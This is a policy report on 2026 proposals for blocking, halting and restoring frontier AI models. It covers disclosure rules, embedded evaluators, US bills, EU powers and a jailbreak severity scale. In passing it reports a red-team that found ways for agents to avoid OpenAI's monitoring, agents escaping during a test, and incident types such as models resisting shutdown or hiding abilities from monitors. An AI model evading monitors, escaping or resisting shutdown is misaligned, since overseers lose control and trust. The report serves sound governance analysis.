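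The EU's early notice could alert officials to a large model before its release. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company never plans to sell. Duties are weaker elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

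Congress could weaken the state duties. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. Unless the final law contained its own reporting rules, the federal government could gain power over releases while California lost its information about internal use. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked senators to let states go beyond the federal minimum and complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

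Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the filings it proposes to use figures that auditors can check, such as the share of computing power that AI uses for research without human direction and the share of its work that people review. The rules would apply only to developers that have trained or begun training a very large model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, also wants Congress to require transparency about automated AI research. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on the disclosure plan in late October, while the president's AI task force was still preparing its recommendations.

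Mandatory disclosure could also encourage concealment, because developers have a reason to test an internal model less thoroughly or describe it vaguely if their report can lead to a ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation partly addresses this by promising that no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. But officials could still restrict a model because of what a report revealed, so developers would also need to know which findings would lead to action.

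### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement the same day. The companies gave the evaluators access within about two months.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

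Inside access has already revealed problems that an outsider could hardly have found. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR described three weeks of tests by two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning training runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

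These arrangements cover internal models directly, which the federal review may not. But they are voluntary, and they apply to two companies that had already agreed to outside scrutiny. A developer that wanted to hide a model from officials could decline to invite evaluators. The evaluators also have no power to stop a dangerous test, though a critical report could embarrass a company into stopping it.

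### What data would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the dates when each frontier model finished training, when staff began using it, when the developer told officials, when it announced the model and when the public got access. If bans cause concealment, the time between internal use and disclosure should have grown after June 2026. It should have grown most for models that are good at hacking, since that was the ability officials acted on. Developers outside the reach of American officials could serve as a comparison group.

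The voluntary effort to slow development complicates this test. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development deliberately, and Amodei's September essay made a similar case. A later release could therefore reflect openly announced caution rather than concealment. To distinguish them, researchers would need to compare the abilities of internal and public models. A real slowdown would hold back both, whereas under concealment the internal models would keep improving and the gap would widen.

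Records of why companies delayed particular models would be stronger evidence than any of these dates. For example, a memo showing that a company postponed a finished model because of the ban on Fable 5 would directly support the hypothesis that bans push development out of sight. The hypothesis would look weak if the gap stayed near two months and developers began showing officials their models earlier. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to collect the dates and test scores now, and could publish them several months later, when competitors would have little use for them.

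## Proposals for blocking and restoring models by rule

A developer can prepare for a ban if the law sets out what would trigger it and what would end it. In the survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found that few laws do.

Perez's survey covers national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and developers' own safety policies. It excludes laws that apply to AI only incidentally, such as vehicle codes. Perez checked each instrument for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to stop, or a duty to build in the ability to stop, and recorded what the halt would affect.

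Seven of the 40 instruments have binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The share is low partly because Perez counted 13 US state laws on companion chatbots. Without them, it would be seven of 27. But only one binding provision, in the EU AI Act, covers a general-purpose model such as Claude Fable 5.

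Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no single office is in charge.

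### Anthropic's proposal

Two days before the June letter, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government could block or reverse a release after outside testing, but only to address the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

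Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act on four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
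3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use.

To prevent favouritism, the agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would also have to ask a court for any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could impose a provisional measure, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework does not specify how long.

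Anthropic offers these protections as options that lawmakers can combine as they like, so Congress could adopt the power to block models without the limits on it. OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

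Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to be able to shut a model down or cut off particular users or kinds of use. The secretary of homeland security could order either step, in proportion to the danger.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires the secretary to first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or escaping control, as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Even the July attack on Hugging Face might not qualify,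 because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records, which would help investigators and make it possible to restore the model. But the order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it.

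### Congress in December 2026

In September a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a broader law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft Stan described also included a power to block unsafe models. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) described it as unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

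Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlighted the role they give to federal testing.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills to consider by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

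| Bill | Who would test models | Main power or limit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (House, discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce could block a release or issue an emergency halt order | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| FRONTIER Act (House, revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

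Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could halt models without most of the bill's other rules in place, much as in June.

None of the three is law, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats then take control of Congress, which should help, though the president could still veto a bill. Meanwhile, the administration has pursued outside checks without legislation. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A voluntary accord that the president and six companies signed in September also calls for audits, but Perez notes that it has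 no provision on halting a system.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with outside experts if necessary, when the developer's information is inadequate or the model may pose a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

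The grounds are less precise than the penalties. The Commission can require developers to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding in return for closing the case. The developer would have to negotiate the terms, as Anthropic did in June.

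The EU also relies on developers to restrain themselves. Companies that sign its code of practice promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company judges the risks of its own model.

### The case against a power to block

Some critics object to any power to license or block models, however carefully Congress writes it. Their most general argument is that regulators don't know enough to weigh the harms and benefits of a complicated technology, so regulation burdens companies without making anyone safer. Amodei acknowledges this concern in his essay, explaining that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because binding rules might have missed the real dangers. He argues that those dangers are now clear enough to regulate.

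The critics can point to some evidence from June. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a highly capable model released. A statute could force officials to publish a standard, but they would still have to work out a good one.

A second objection is that Anthropic is seeking strict rules that would lock in its own dominance, an accusation that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted critics would make. The revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this by exempting small companies, but they would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

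Critics also fear that officials would use the power to reward friends, and that delays would help China. David Sacks made the argument about China against the May draft of the president's executive order. Both concerns are reasonable, but they would remain if Congress did nothing, because officials have already stopped one release and limited another without a licensing law.

The main alternative is to punish people who misuse AI. Executive Order 14409 already directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting hackers who use AI. Prosecution leaves useful models on the market, but it comes after the harm and rarely reaches attackers in hostile countries.

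### A scale for jailbreaks

All these designs need a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with its Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
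- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The result therefore depends most on the assessment of capability gain, which developers and officials are most likely to dispute.

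The draft scale covers only cybersecurity, so it would not help with a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon. It also rates only ways around safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for its partners, so the scale could not have rated the danger of a partner with links to China.

The scale scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. If all the leading models had the same serious weakness, a jailbreak of any one of them would score low, because attackers could get nearly the same help from the others. The scale is useful for comparing models, but officials would also need to measure how much harm attackers could do with all of them together.

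A scale written by developers also needs outside checking. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An outside laboratory could check a score by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model, rival models and ordinary security tools. Officials would still have to decide what score justifies a ban.

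### The June dispute under each design

In June, Anthropic said Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing new, which would make it CJS-0. The administration's allies said it gave attackers a cyberweapon, which would mean a high capability gain. Discoverability would also be high in that case, since Amazon found the technique within two days.

The table applies three of the designs to the bypass as if they had been in force.

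| | Anthropic's framework | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A court, at an agency's request | Secretary of homeland security | European Commission |
| On what evidence? | A finding by the developer or a disinterested evaluator | A covered incident outside testing | Normally the Commission's own evaluation |
| How fast? | At once if the danger is imminent | At once after an incident | No fixed deadline |
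| What appeal? | Fast-track court review | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | The EU courts |
| What restores access? | A correction, or a court's refusal to uphold the order | The secretary or a court | The Commission or a court |
| If Anthropic is right | No order | No order | Probably questions, but no restriction |
| If the government is right | A provisional order once an evaluator confirms the danger | No order until there is serious harm | A required fix or restriction, in the EU only |

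Under Anthropic's framework, Amazon's report would not have been enough to block the model, because evaluators must have no financial interest in the developer and Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic. An independent evaluator would have had to confirm the finding, and the NSA's own tests would not have counted unless the law made a government body an official evaluator. If the government was right about the danger, this rule would have left the model online while officials looked for an eligible evaluator to repeat the NSA's work.

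The AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered the Fable 5 case, whether or not officials were right about the danger. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and Fable 5 was doing what its users asked, so there was no covered incident. This protects developers from false alarms, but if the danger was real, officials would have had to wait for an attack. The bill is better suited to a model that escapes control than to one that helps human criminals.

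The MONITOR Act would have moved the decision ahead of the launch. Earlier testers had found no universal jailbreak, so an independent verifier would probably have approved Fable 5. Amazon's discovery would then have raised the question of when officials can withdraw an approval.

The SAFE AI Act would have left the emergency decision with the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter. On either account, he could have acted within hours if he believed the danger was serious. Acting that quickly would have been the best result if he was right about the danger, but Anthropic would have had little protection if he was wrong.

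### Emergency orders that expire

Notice, reasons and a right of appeal let developers predict what officials will do. They also take time, and if the danger is real, attackers can exploit the model in the meantime. Suppose a model gives its users a benefit of b a day and, if the danger is real, would cause harm of h a day. Switching it off makes sense when the chance that the danger is real exceeds b/h, so if the harm would be ten times the benefit, a chance above 10% is enough.

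This is why officials can reasonably act on thin evidence on the first day. They should then gather better evidence and apply the same threshold to it. If they first estimate a 15% chance of real danger and tests lower that estimate to 5%, they should restore the model.

The effect of these rules depends heavily on what happens when officials do nothing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the model stays offline. Perez describes a proposal that goes further, in which AI chips stop working unless someone regularly renews their authorisation. An emergency order with an expiry date instead requires officials to justify each extension. Italy's urgent order against ChatGPT, for example, would have lapsed unless the full board confirmed it.

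A similar order for AI models might work as follows. The 48-hour and five-day periods come from the AI Kill Switch Act. Fourteen days is the usual limit on a restraining order that a US federal judge grants without hearing the other side, though the judge can extend it.

1. On the first day, officials name the model and the type of danger, and choose the mildest measure that would contain it, such as disabling one capability.
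2. Within 48 hours, they give the developer their evidence, in secret if necessary, and the test the model must pass to return.
3. By the fifth day, a body that did not issue the order runs that test on the model and its closest rivals.
4. After 14 days, the order ends unless a judge extends it.

If Anthropic was right in June, the comparison with rival models could have brought Fable 5 back around June 17, two weeks before its actual return. Had the comparison instead supported the government by showing that Fable 5 gave attackers something other models did not, officials could have asked a judge to extend the order beyond June 26, citing the finding by CAISI and the NSA that Anthropic's first fixes were inadequate.

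Five days may be too short to discover what a bypass can do on difficult code, so a reassuring test result could be wrong. A developer might also do the minimum and wait for the order to expire, which it could not do in June. Judges would probably defer to officials who cite classified evidence, and officials might issue a new order whenever an old one ended. Congress could limit repeated orders by requiring new evidence for a second order against the same model, but it would have to let officials act again if someone found a different and more dangerous bypass.
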